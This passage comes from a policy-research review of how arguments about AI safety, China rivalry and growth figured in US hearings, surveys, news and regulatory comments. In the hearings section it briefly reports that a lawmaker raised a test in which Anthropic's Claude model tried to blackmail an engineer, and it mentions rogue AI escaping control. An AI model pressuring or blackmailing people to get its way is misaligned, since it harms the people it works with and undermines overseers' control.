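The best evidence from outside the United States is an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals with randomly varied features. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. This preference was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, and weaker among people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job. Legislators often belong to that group, so they may find the growth argument more appealing than their voters do.

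A lawmaker who rejects AI rules and cites China is therefore unlikely to be following majority opinion. That makes the lawmaker's own convictions, party leaders or lobbying more likely explanations, but doesn't help to choose between them. Most voters can also favour a rule without caring enough to punish lawmakers who vote against it. Dan Cassino, director of the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, said before the 2026 midterm elections that no candidates seemed to be "running hard" on AI regulation and safety, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*.

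In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) tried to measure whether candidates lose votes because of their positions on AI. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal preemption of state AI laws. Each respondent read about a Republican or Democratic candidate with one randomly chosen position and said whether it made them more or less likely to support the candidate. Republican candidates who backed preemption lost support in the most strongly Republican states, even among Republican-leaning voters, but not in other states. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor judges of how they will vote. They also tested only the candidates' positions, not the arguments for them.

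The effect of a promise could also depend on who makes it. In Verasight's June 2026 poll, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% of respondents thought AI companies designed their regulatory proposals mainly to benefit themselves, and only 9% thought the main aim was to protect the public. A promised technical fix might persuade more people if it came from a university scientist than from an AI company.

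### The missing experiment

No randomised test of the promised technical fix on the public has come to light, and Schiff and Schiff did not include one in their experiment on legislators. Researchers could fill the gap by repeating the email study shortly before state legislatures consider bills that require safety testing. They would divide the legislators at random into four groups:

- The control group would receive only a description of the sender.
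- The technical-fix group would read that leading scientists expect research to make advanced AI safe within a few years.
- The competition group would read that China is close behind and that new rules would slow American companies.
- The growth group would read that the rules would cost the state investment and jobs.

The emails should have the same sender and length. They should quote real experts accurately, since the recipients may soon vote on the subject. Each email would link to the same short brief against required testing and to a form asking for the legislator's position. Clicks on the brief would measure interest in the case against the bill, and the form would measure opinion. Researchers could later check who sponsored the bills and how each legislator voted.

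How many legislators this would take depends on how many respond to the plain email. The calculation below tries three assumed rates and borrows the 30% increase from Schiff and Schiff. It uses the conventional standard of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that respond in two groups, the number needed in each group is

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

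| Response to the plain email | Response to an argument that adds 30% | Legislators per group to detect that argument's effect | Legislators per group to tell it from an argument that adds 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.5% | 3,780 | 16,000 |
| 10% | 13% | 1,770 | 7,500 |
| 20% | 26% | 770 | 3,220 |

If 10% of legislators respond to the plain email, the experiment would need four groups of 1,770, or 7,080 people in total, which is almost every state legislator in the country. Too few would be left for a fifth group that read both the promise and the warning about China. If 5% respond, comparing even one argument with the control group would take more state legislators than the country has.

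Ranking the arguments is even harder. At a 10% response rate, distinguishing an argument that increases responses by 30% from one that increases them by 15% would take about 15,000 legislators, twice the number available. An email experiment could probably show whether the promise of a fix gets a response at all, but it could show whether the promise works better or worse than the China argument only if the difference were large.

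Asking legislators for their opinions directly would require fewer people, if they answered. If 65% of the control group supported required testing and a persuasive argument cut that to 55%, each group would need about 370 replies to detect that difference. That is nearly 1,500 in all, so one in five state legislators would have to reply. A survey of the public would be much easier to run but might need to be large. Detecting an effect as small as the 2.6 points that Battiston and colleagues found for their optimistic statement would require about 5,400 people in each group, roughly twice as many as read that statement.

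## What witnesses and lawmakers said in hearings

Congressional committees hold hearings to question outside witnesses in public, often while considering a law. The chair, a member of the majority party, largely decides the subject and who testifies. In hearings on AI since 2023, witnesses who said nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI safe gave this as a reason to regulate. Members of both parties cited rivalry with China, but to support opposite policies.

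### Three beliefs in six Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Three hearings dealt with general rules for AI, and the others with journalism, faked election material and the views of industry insiders. Leach classified the witnesses by the interest they represented, then marked passages of testimony, most about three lines long, and grouped them into themes.

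Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses often voiced and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American AI companies advance the country's values and interests against those of rivals such as China. Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism". Senators sometimes dropped the companies' caveats. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said its tools might one day help cure cancer but could not yet do so. Two months later Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

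The three ideas do not include the belief that researchers will soon solve alignment. This is some evidence that the belief was uncommon, because Leach was looking for ideas about technological progress that serve the industry, and a promised technical fix would have fit well. But Leach did not look for this promise specifically or count how often each idea came up, so he may have left out a few instances.

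Leach was also the study's only coder, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same themes. Leach began with a critical view of the industry, which sometimes affects the interpretation of the testimony. For example, Leach quotes Altman's wish to protect small companies and open-source developers as an argument for "unfettered AI development", but Altman immediately went on to propose that the most powerful systems "be licensed in a very intense way". Leach also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth $14 quadrillion as a sign of how widely people shared the industry's optimism, but Russell next warned that machines might take control.

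The witness counts are inconsistent too. Leach's description of the method gives 21 witnesses, as does the appendix, but the findings say that ten of 16 were industry representatives. Ten is a clear majority of 16 but slightly less than half of 21. The appendix labels eight witnesses as purely industry and another five as having a mixed or former connection, including Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, two scientists who asked for strict rules. Leach also places a remark by Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, in a hearing at which he did not testify. None of these errors affects the absence of a promised fix, but they weaken the claim that industry witnesses "overwhelmingly" dominated.

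### 2023: unsolved safety as a reason for rules

The first of the six hearings took place in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman told senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing its GPT-4 model before release. He still said that government intervention would be "critical" as models grew more powerful, and proposed an agency that would license the most capable models, set safety tests and require independent audits.

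Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted a safety review before any wide release, like the one for new drugs, because nobody could guarantee that current systems were safe. Christina Montgomery of IBM instead favoured rules for particular high-risk uses of AI, enforced by existing agencies, and opposed a new regulator. Lindsey Graham, a Republican, replied that he could not understand how such a transformative technology could do without one.

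The senators' own case for acting relied heavily on the example of social media. At least five of them, including Graham and the Democrats Dick Durbin and Chris Coons, called Congress's failure to regulate it a mistake they should not repeat. This argument does not depend on any view about alignment or China. Durbin recalled that the government had been inclined to give young internet companies "breathing space", and said he was unhappy with the result.

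Two months later, in July, all three witnesses before the subcommittee cited unsolved technical problems in support of regulation. Bengio said existing methods were "not demonstrably safe" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He asked for licences, liability and much more safety research, and estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely. He did not think regulation could eliminate the danger, so he also wanted governments to fund research on defences.

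Russell told the senators that researchers would eventually develop provably safe AI, which legislators could then make mandatory. "Until then, we need real regulation", he said. He also thought regulation would help produce such AI. By his figures, start-ups trying to build human-level AI were receiving about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's basic research. No public agency could match that. But if companies had to withdraw any system that broke certain rules until they could show it would never do so again, they would have to spend their own money on understanding their systems.

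Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told the same hearing that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy", much less developed than for aircraft or cars. He asked Congress to fund research on measurement and to consider requiring models to pass safety tests before release. He accepted that such standards might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary. In 2024, by contrast, he cited the immaturity of the science as a reason against prescriptive legislation in California.

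Amodei also wrote about foreign rivals, without naming China. He defended Anthropic's decision to build powerful AI partly by arguing that if the United States gave up the technology, it would pass to adversaries. He also argued that controlling the supply of advanced chips would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". He added that the best protections against powerful AI often involve powerful AI. This comes close to promising a technical fix, but he used the point to justify building the systems, not to oppose testing them.

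### The pause that senators ruled out

Senators who wanted to regulate AI did not support pausing its development. In March 2023 thousands of people, including Marcus, Bengio and Russell, signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. At the May hearing the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, asked the witnesses whether they agreed. Altman preferred safety standards to what he called a "calendar clock pause" (the transcript prints his answer under Hawley's name). Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Even Marcus said he was more concerned with stopping companies from releasing systems to 100 million people without outside review than with stopping the research.

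Blumenthal then said that "the world won't wait" and that adversaries were moving ahead. He supported "safeguards and protections" but not a complete stop. Cory Booker, another Democrat, said that nobody had the power to enforce a pause and that "this thing is a race". In July Blumenthal again said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush with very few law enforcers. Leach treats this July remark as an example of the belief that AI is inevitable. Blumenthal's comment in May suggests that he doubted a pause partly because of rivalry with other countries.

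Both senators ruled out a pause because they thought it would fail when others carried on developing AI, but they were open to licences, tests and a new agency. Neither said that a pause was unnecessary because researchers would soon make AI safe. They were not voting on a pause, so their remarks can't show whether the competition argument would have decided such a vote.

### 2025: winning the race

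In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate, this time to the Commerce Committee, for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" with Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that the four urged a hands-off approach to AI and calls this a notable shift for Altman. Fortune (2025) contrasts his testimony with his earlier request for a licensing agency and describes the hearing as all about the geopolitical stakes. The committee's Republican chair, Ted Cruz, said that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to PBS.

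One exchange shows how far Altman had moved. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, to help develop standards. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Su, Intrator and Smith answered yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Cantwell had introduced the question as one about competitiveness, so she was using the AI race to argue for technical standards. She also wanted other countries to adopt American AI faster, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*.

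The two hearings do not show that Altman changed his mind, or why he would have. The chair in 2023 was a Democrat who asked about rules, and the chair in 2025 was a Republican who asked about winning. Altman had also argued from competition in 2023. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency, Altman's first answer was that it might slow American industry and let "China or somebody else" move faster. At the time, he treated this as a risk to manage when designing the agency. OpenAI's position moved again in 2026, when Lehane asked for mandatory rules covering the leading laboratories.

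In June 2025 a House committee devoted to competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reports that Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, called safety and speed "conflicting values" and asked whether pursuing safety might make America lose the race. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, worried more that the country would regulate too much and move too slowly. He suspected that China was having "no parallel conversation" about the risks, but Abiri describes mandatory security assessments in China, which count against this.

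Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that acting early could prevent heavy regulation later. Clark wanted a federal framework because, without one, an accident could lead to extreme overregulation. Beall blamed a similar overcorrection for the country's lack of nuclear power and said that "smart guardrails" now could prevent another. Clark also told Johnson that safety need not slow the industry, since seat belts and airbags had helped carmakers sell more cars. That comparison suits faults that customers notice, but it is less reassuring when the danger is mainly to people who never bought the product.

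In December 2025 another Anthropic executive, Chhabra, concentrated on chips in his testimony to a Senate foreign relations subcommittee. In *Statement for the Record*, Chhabra (2025) told senators that access to advanced chips was the most important factor they could control in preventing China from closing the gap. He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's and that companies produced perhaps a hundred times as many. He asked for strict, binding export controls on chips and the machines that make them. For AI safety, he proposed that the United States and its allies promote voluntary standards, under which developers would test models before release and publish the results.

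Chhabra's testimony differed from that of Amodei, who had suggested compulsory tests two years earlier, but Anthropic may still have supported such tests. Chhabra was addressing a subcommittee on East Asia about standards to share with allies, which he said could be a step toward coordinated regulation. His testimony shows that the competition argument can be used to support strict rules. The rules he wanted would bind chip exporters and limit Chinese rivals, so they would also benefit Anthropic commercially, although the company says it gave up near-term profit by refusing Chinese-owned customers.

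### 2026: one race, opposite bills

In January 2026, Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, told a House subcommittee that talk of winning the AI race with China had become "commonplace", and asked what strategies lay behind it. Roll Call, which reported the remark, traces the theme back to at least 2016, when Ted Cruz warned at a Senate hearing against ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia. The competition argument therefore predates both ChatGPT and the companies' 2025 testimony, though it had become far more prominent by 2026.

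Republicans often used the AI race to argue for fewer rules. Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, invoked an "AI arms race" when his committee took up a bill on critical minerals, which chipmakers need. The bill would let the president waive some environmental requirements for refineries that process them. Andy Barr pointed to China's new coal-fired power stations to argue for more American coal.

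At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing the same month, the senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, agreed that America must lead and concluded that Congress should restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China. He accused the Trump administration of bargaining with export controls in trade talks. The committee's Republican chair, Brian Mast, also cited the arms race to support a bill that would require certain chips to carry a mechanism that verifies their location. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that people use the race to "unlock" policies as different as federal preemption of state laws and export controls.

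The table shows the positions speakers took in these hearings. The last column lists what each wanted the law to require, because someone can favour strict rules on chips and light ones on AI models.

| Hearing | Speaker | Main arguments | Position on binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary, May 2023 | Altman, OpenAI | Growing danger; American leadership | For licences, tests and audits of the most capable models |
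| Senate Judiciary, May 2023 | Marcus, New York University | Nobody can guarantee safety | For review before wide release and a new agency |
| Senate Judiciary, May 2023 | Montgomery, IBM | Public trust; protecting innovation | For rules on high-risk uses; against a new agency |
| Senate Judiciary, July 2023 | Amodei, Anthropic | Unsolved safety; immature science; competition | For compulsory tests, even if they slow development |
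| Senate Judiciary, July 2023 | Bengio, University of Montreal | Unsolved safety | For licences and liability |
| Senate Judiciary, July 2023 | Russell, University of California, Berkeley | Unsolved safety, with a solution expected eventually | For licences, testing and forced recalls |
| Senate Commerce, May 2025 | Altman, Su, Intrator and Smith | Competition; growth | For a hands-off approach |
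| House China committee, June 2025 | Clark, Anthropic | Competition; safety; fear of a later overreaction | For a federal framework |
| House China committee, June 2025 | Beall, AI Policy Network | Competition; fear of a later overreaction | For federal guardrails |
| House China committee, June 2025 | Mahnken, defence think tank | Competition | Against "overregulation" |
| Senate Foreign Relations, December 2025 | Chhabra, Anthropic | Competition | For export controls; voluntary safety standards |
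| House Energy and Commerce, January 2026 | Guthrie, Republican | Competition | For waiving some environmental rules |
| House Foreign Affairs, January 2026 | Meeks, Democrat | Competition | For limits on chip sales to China |

The hearing titles also changed, from "Rules for Artificial Intelligence" in 2023 to "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party" in 2026. Part of the change comes from comparing different committees. A committee on China would have discussed China in any year, and the Judiciary subcommittee might still have asked about liability in 2026. Control of the Senate also passed from Democrats to Republicans in January 2025. A fairer comparison would follow one committee over several years and code all its AI hearings.

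### Looking for a lawmaker who relied on a fix

No lawmaker has come to light who told a hearing that Congress should reject a rule because researchers would soon make AI safe. The May 2023 hearing is a useful place to look, since senators from both parties discussed licences, a new agency and a pause at length, and several had doubts. They gave these reasons:

- John Kennedy, a Republican, feared that members who didn't understand AI would regulate it in a way that damaged it.
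- Hawley expected any new agency to end up serving the companies it regulated, and preferred to let people sue them.
- Mazie Hirono, a Democrat, could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover so vast a technology.
- Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency without enough money and scientists.

Among lawmakers, Coons came closest to citing a technical solution. He asked Altman whether constitutional AI, which gives a model written principles, would work better than training it on every kind of harmful content. But he was comparing two technical methods, and in the same remarks he said Congress must not wait as long to regulate AI as it did before trying to regulate social media. Among witnesses, Montgomery came closest, saying that AI systems "are within our control today, as are the solutions". In her next sentence, she asked for "clear, reasonable policy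 and sound guardrails".

In July 2023 Blumenthal wanted the new agency to invest in technical research on countermeasures against AI that escaped control, as well as write rules. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself. Russell said no, and she concluded that Congress would have to impose a structure.

At a House China committee hearing in June 2025, Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, raised a test in which Anthropic's Claude model had tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark said that safety testing might reduce such risks, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt much better. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that nobody should release advanced AI, American or Chinese, until they knew it was safe. He was preparing a bill to require that human-level AI be aligned with human values.

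Reports of the later hearings quote only a fraction of the questioning, so there may be a counterexample from 2025 or 2026, but if so, it was not a prominent theme. The people who most clearly said they expected technical progress, Russell above all, used that expectation to argue for regulation.

### How much the silence proves

Bengio, Russell and Marcus wanted strict rules, so they had no reason to claim that research would make rules unnecessary, and their silence is weak evidence that the claim had little appeal in 2023. Montgomery's testimony is better evidence. IBM opposed a new agency, so the claim would have helped her case, but she pointed instead to existing regulators and to the difference between a technology and its uses. The four executives who asked for a hands-off approach in 2025 had a similar motive, and a full coding of their hearing would test the claim's appeal better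 than Leach's six hearings do.

Witnesses also had reasons not to mention a fix they believed in. Those before the Judiciary subcommittee testified under oath, and if an executive had given a date for solving alignment, senators could have quoted it later. OpenAI did not publicly set itself a four-year deadline until July 2023, so no senator could have cited it at the May hearing. The choice of witnesses also affected what was said, because if a chair who wants a bill invites three scientists who are worried about AI, nobody on the panel will say that the problem is nearly solved.

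The senators' own silence about technical fixes is weaker evidence. It shows that they did not find the promise of such fixes useful as a public argument against rules, but each senator had only seven minutes for questions, and some may have had faith in engineers but no time to mention it.

Lawmakers also heard from AI executives in private. In May 2023, Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for meeting privately with senators to help guide their work, and Booker mentioned an earlier conversation with Altman. Amodei offered any senator a private briefing on biological weapons and said that Anthropic had already briefed other officials. An executive could have promised a safety fix in such a meeting without leaving a public record. Lawmakers heard the case for racing China in private as well. Blumenthal, who also sat on the Armed Services Committee, said that classified briefings on AI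 and national security had "abounded" there.

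## Counts of arguments in submissions, news reports and lawmakers' messages

Leach sorted the testimony of a few dozen invited hearing witnesses into themes but didn't count how often each theme came up. Other researchers have studied much larger collections of news reports, written comments to federal agencies, and posts by members of Congress. None of them reports the promised technical fix as a common argument, though some of their studies were more likely than others to detect it.

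### Justifications in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched 100 news articles for signs of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. They listed 27 ways this can happen, such as lobbying, officials taking jobs in industry, and companies disregarding existing laws, and found 249 instances. They also found narratives meant to justify such conduct in 49 of the articles, and grouped these narratives into 11 kinds.

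| Narrative | Share of articles | What people claim | Closest argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation stifles innovation | 16% | Rules hold back progress | Growth |
| Red tape | 15% | Rules are excessive, unnecessary or obsolete | Growth |
| National interest | 12–15% | The country or bloc will fall behind in the AI race | Competition |
| Competitiveness | 12% | Productivity and competitiveness matter more than oversight | Growth |
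| Inconsistent rules | 7% | Existing rules are unclear or differ from place to place | Growth |
| First innovation, then regulation | Rare | Regulators should wait until the technology matures | Immature science |
| Regulation limits freedoms and rights | Rare | Rules keep useful products from people or amount to censorship | None |
| Lawmakers misunderstand technology | Rare | Companies are better placed to find problems | Existing safeguards suffice |
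| Self-regulation | Rare | Voluntary pledges and codes are preferable to law | Existing safeguards suffice |
| AI as a collective need | Rare | Society needs AI too much for law to hinder it | None |
| Reduce government inefficiencies | Rare | Bureaucracy is waste | None |

None of the 11 narratives is a promise that researchers will make AI safe. Weaker forms of technical reassurance appear only in the rare narratives about waiting for the technology to mature, trusting companies to find problems, and relying on voluntary codes.

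Readers who saw a claim that a company would soon solve alignment could have recorded it as one of two of the 27 mechanisms, playing down risks or posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action, instead of as a narrative. But they described narratives in their own words and could have written down any justification they saw. The articles also included coverage of the UK's AI safety summit in late 2023, when a promised fix would have been topical because OpenAI had announced its Superalignment team a few months earlier.

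An article could contain several narratives, so adding the shares together would count some articles twice. Even so, if "stifles innovation" counts as a growth argument, growth appeared in at least 16 articles and competition with other countries in at most 15. Growth's lead is probably larger, because it appeared in more than 16 articles unless every article about red tape and competitiveness also mentioned innovation.

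The choice of articles strongly affected these figures. Birhane and colleagues drew 25 at random from 100 that experts had shared in a private forum, a collection deliberately focused on regulation and capture. The other 75 came from Reuters and dated from three periods around international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Among the narratives with a published breakdown, "red tape" was the most common in the experts' articles (seven of 25) and "stifles innovation" in the Reuters ones (ten of 75). Counts of news stories reflect what journalists found worth reporting, and summit coverage rarely includes private lobbying.

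Two people read each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. These figures cover only the mechanisms. The narratives had no fixed list, and another team might have grouped them differently, so a one-point gap between innovation and red tape means little.

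Birhane and colleagues judged that a government had adopted the industry's framing in eight of the 12 articles with the competitiveness narrative, five articles about innovation and five about red tape. This is their most relevant result for lawmakers' own reasoning, but the articles can't confirm that the ideas came from industry. A government that wants economic growth will talk about competitiveness even if no company has suggested it. Birhane and colleagues say that their results do not show whether any mechanism or narrative affected regulation.

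### What companies asked the White House for

Submissions to government show companies' arguments in their own words. In February 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on an AI Action Plan, and the White House (2025) later published more than 10,000 replies. An executive order in January had already made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global dominance" in AI, so companies had reason to write about rivalry with China whatever their own views of it.

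OpenAI (2025) invoked competition with China throughout its submission, which Lehane signed. The company warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. It said that R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, showed that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It also listed American state laws among China's strategic advantages, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones.

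OpenAI counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. It proposed protecting companies from state rules on the most capable models if they chose to work with the federal government on security. It gave California's SB 1047 as an example of such rules. The federal government would also coordinate technical standards for testing these models, but companies would take part voluntarily.

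OpenAI often combined its growth argument with the competition argument. It wrote that building data centres and power lines would create hundreds of thousands of jobs, and that if America didn't move quickly, hundreds of billions of dollars in investment would go to projects backed by China.

OpenAI never wrote that alignment research would make state safety laws unnecessary. This omission is better evidence than silence at a hearing because the company wanted relief from those laws, had time to choose its arguments, and had publicly set a 2027 deadline for solving the core technical problems. But its Superalignment team had broken up ten months earlier, so repeating the promise might have invited awkward questions. OpenAI was also writing to an administration that cared more about winning the AI race than about safety, and may have seen no need to reassure it.

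Anthropic (2025) also cited China, but mainly to ask the government to do more. It wanted the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tests models, and to build the government's capacity to evaluate American and foreign systems. It reported that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development, and that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most questions on the subject even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anthropic expected much more powerful systems as early as late 2026.

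Anthropic wrote that companies "should be required" to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them, but that the government first needed the capacity to produce and weigh that evidence. This resembles the immature-science argument, except that Anthropic named a step the government could take immediately to make the science more mature.

Anthropic also wanted tighter export controls. It asked the administration to restrict the H20, a chip designed for sale to China, and to lower the limit of 1,700 advanced chips, worth about $40 million, that buyers in many countries could order without review. OpenAI, which like Anthropic argued from competition, wanted more countries to qualify for easy access to American chips so that they would build on American technology instead of Chinese.

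On growth, Anthropic proposed that the country build 50 gigawatts of extra power for AI by 2027, and warned that developers might otherwise have to move work overseas. It also wanted federal agencies to find every task in which employees process text, images, audio or video, and to give those employees AI tools.

Google made a similar case to OpenAI's. Abiri quotes it describing a "global AI competition" in which policy decisions would determine the outcome. According to Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* (2025), Google complained that copyright and privacy laws can "impede appropriate access to data" for training models, and both companies' proposals pointed towards less regulation.

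The administration published its plan in July 2025. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission. It welcomed faster permits for data centres and energy projects, wider use of AI in government, and stronger safety testing, but called strict export controls and transparency standards for AI developers crucial next steps. In a letter that October, OpenAI (2025) was pleased that the plan recognised how far America's lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy.

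These matches are weak evidence of influence, because the administration already wanted much of what the companies requested. In March, Anthropic praised the administration's efforts to expand the energy supply as "a Day 1 priority", and OpenAI endorsed ways of financing data centres that the administration had proposed. Companies also have reason to claim credit afterwards.

Requests that went against the administration's wishes would be a better test. The two requests that Anthropic still listed as unfinished would bind chip exporters and AI developers, while the ones it celebrated would mostly offer help or have the government do something itself. This pattern suggests that the administration chose the advice it liked. OpenAI's main request isn't evidence either way, because the company acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws.

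### Evidence in public comments

Companies are only some of those who answer such requests. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares AI consultations in three countries and finds that the mix of respondents varied with outreach, consultation design and local concerns. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the responses and firms 24%. Different outreach or design could have changed which arguments looked popular.

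*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, by Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington, avoids part of this problem by comparing what different groups put in their comments. The researchers collected responses to 40 federal requests for comment on AI, each of which later led to an official document, such as guidance or a report. They removed comments under two pages and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, including letters in which artists and small businesses objected to what OpenAI and Google wanted on copyright. That left 2,664 of the 13,698 comments. A language model then extracted the sources each comment cited.

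The study tests the idea of information capture, in which AI companies win by flooding officials with technical material. If that were so, their comments should contain more evidence than other people's, but they contained less. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, and a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten.

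Businesses also relied more on websites than on research. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues think this thin evidence conflicts with companies' calls for "evidence-based policymaking", and suspect the calls may be a way to delay rules.

The result is evidence against flooding as the main route to influence, but doesn't rule it out. Businesses sent 709 of the comments, more than any other group, and comparing comments at equal length ignores any advantage businesses gain from writing more or longer ones. A company can also describe its own tests in great detail without citing anything, and Tran and colleagues left out reports attached to comments. Trade associations, which usually represent industry, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so firms may leave the documented arguments to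 their associations.

A company that told officials its safety research would make rules unnecessary would probably cite that research, so citations also give an indirect indication of how often companies made this argument. Tran and colleagues found only 117 citations by businesses to research papers from their own organisations, on all subjects, or about one for every six business comments. Nearly two-thirds were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. The count excludes citations to companies' own websites, where AI developers publish much of their safety work, so it is only weak evidence that the argument was rare.

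Even when an agency cites a company's comment, the company may not have influenced the rule. Tran and colleagues report a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record that will stand up in court while keeping control of the policy. Counting each citation as a success for the commenter would therefore greatly overstate the commenter's influence. Some of the changes in the remaining third may also have had other causes.

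Other research by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, which Tran and colleagues also cite, found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had a disproportionate effect on final rules. Neither Love nor Yackee studied AI rules in particular, and many of the AI requests that Tran and colleagues examined have not yet produced a binding rule to compare with the comments.

### Who led Congress

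Daniel Schiff, one of the two researchers behind the email experiment on state legislators, studied whether politicians follow the public's arguments about AI or the other way round. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) is based on Twitter (now X) posts and New York Times articles from January 2017 to December 2019. Schiff used keyword lists to identify three frames, or ways of presenting the issue. The economic frame covered innovation and growth, the ethical frame covered social harms such as bias and threats to safety, and the competition frame covered rivalry with other countries, mainly China. One message could contain several frames.

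| Source | Messages or articles about AI | Economic | Ethical | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | 4,895,518 | 19% | 5% | 4% |
| Posts by members of Congress | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| New York Times articles | 5,773 | 90% | 68% | 69% |

The newspaper's figures are high partly because a long article is more likely than a short post to contain a keyword. In posts on AI by members of Congress, the economic and ethical frames were almost equally common overall, but the ethical frame grew from almost nothing to about half of the posts and overtook the economic one. The competition frame grew from almost nothing to about a quarter.

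Schiff then tested whether attention in one group predicted attention in another. When public posting about AI rose by one standard deviation, a typical week-to-week variation, members of Congress posted about 22% more than their usual weekly number. The increase was 20% for the economic frame. The estimates for ethics (13%) and competition (4%) were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Congress had little effect on the public, at most about 3%. A second method, which measured effects over the following weeks and also included the newspaper, gave similar results.

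The public therefore seems to have led Congress on AI in general and on its economic promise. This gives some support to the idea that politicians hear the growth argument from the public as well as from companies. But people who post with the hashtag "#AI" are likely to be unusually keen on the technology. A product launch or news event could also have prompted both groups to post, with politicians responding slightly later. Schiff warns against treating the results as proof of causation.

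The keywords also don't show which policy a politician wanted. The study couldn't have identified the promised technical fix as a separate frame, because "safety" counted as an ethical keyword whether the writer was worried or reassured. Schiff notes that a distinct "AI safety" frame became popular only later. A repeat of the study for 2023 to 2026 would need to separate messages that call safety unsolved from messages that expect researchers to solve it.

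The competition frame spread in Congress with no sign that members were following the public or the New York Times. Members posted about it only around once a week on average, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Schiff suggests that politicians may instead have looked to specialists in geopolitics and defence, which would fit Blumenthal's later remark about frequent classified briefings on AI. If so, lawmakers picked up the argument in conversations that counts of public messages don't include.

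## Lobbying records, campaign money and insiders' accounts

Arguments about AI reach lawmakers privately in several ways, including classified briefings. Lobbyists meet officials and their aides, trade associations pay for trips, and political committees spend money on elections. Disclosure laws reveal some of this activity, usually who met whom or how much it cost, but they rarely require anyone to publish what the lobbyists argued.

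### What each register leaves out

In the United States, companies and lobbying firms must report on their federal lobbying every quarter. They must disclose a total sum, the lobbyists' names, the subjects and bills involved, and the chambers or agencies they contacted. They don't have to name the officials they met, say which side they took or break down the total by subject. Someone who spends less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying doesn't count as a lobbyist, so a company need not name a chief executive who visits a few senators.

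In the EU, organisations report their annual lobbying costs in the Transparency Register, usually as a range covering all subjects. The European Commission also publishes details of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. These records miss much of the lobbying of national governments in their own capitals, even though national ministers must approve most EU laws.
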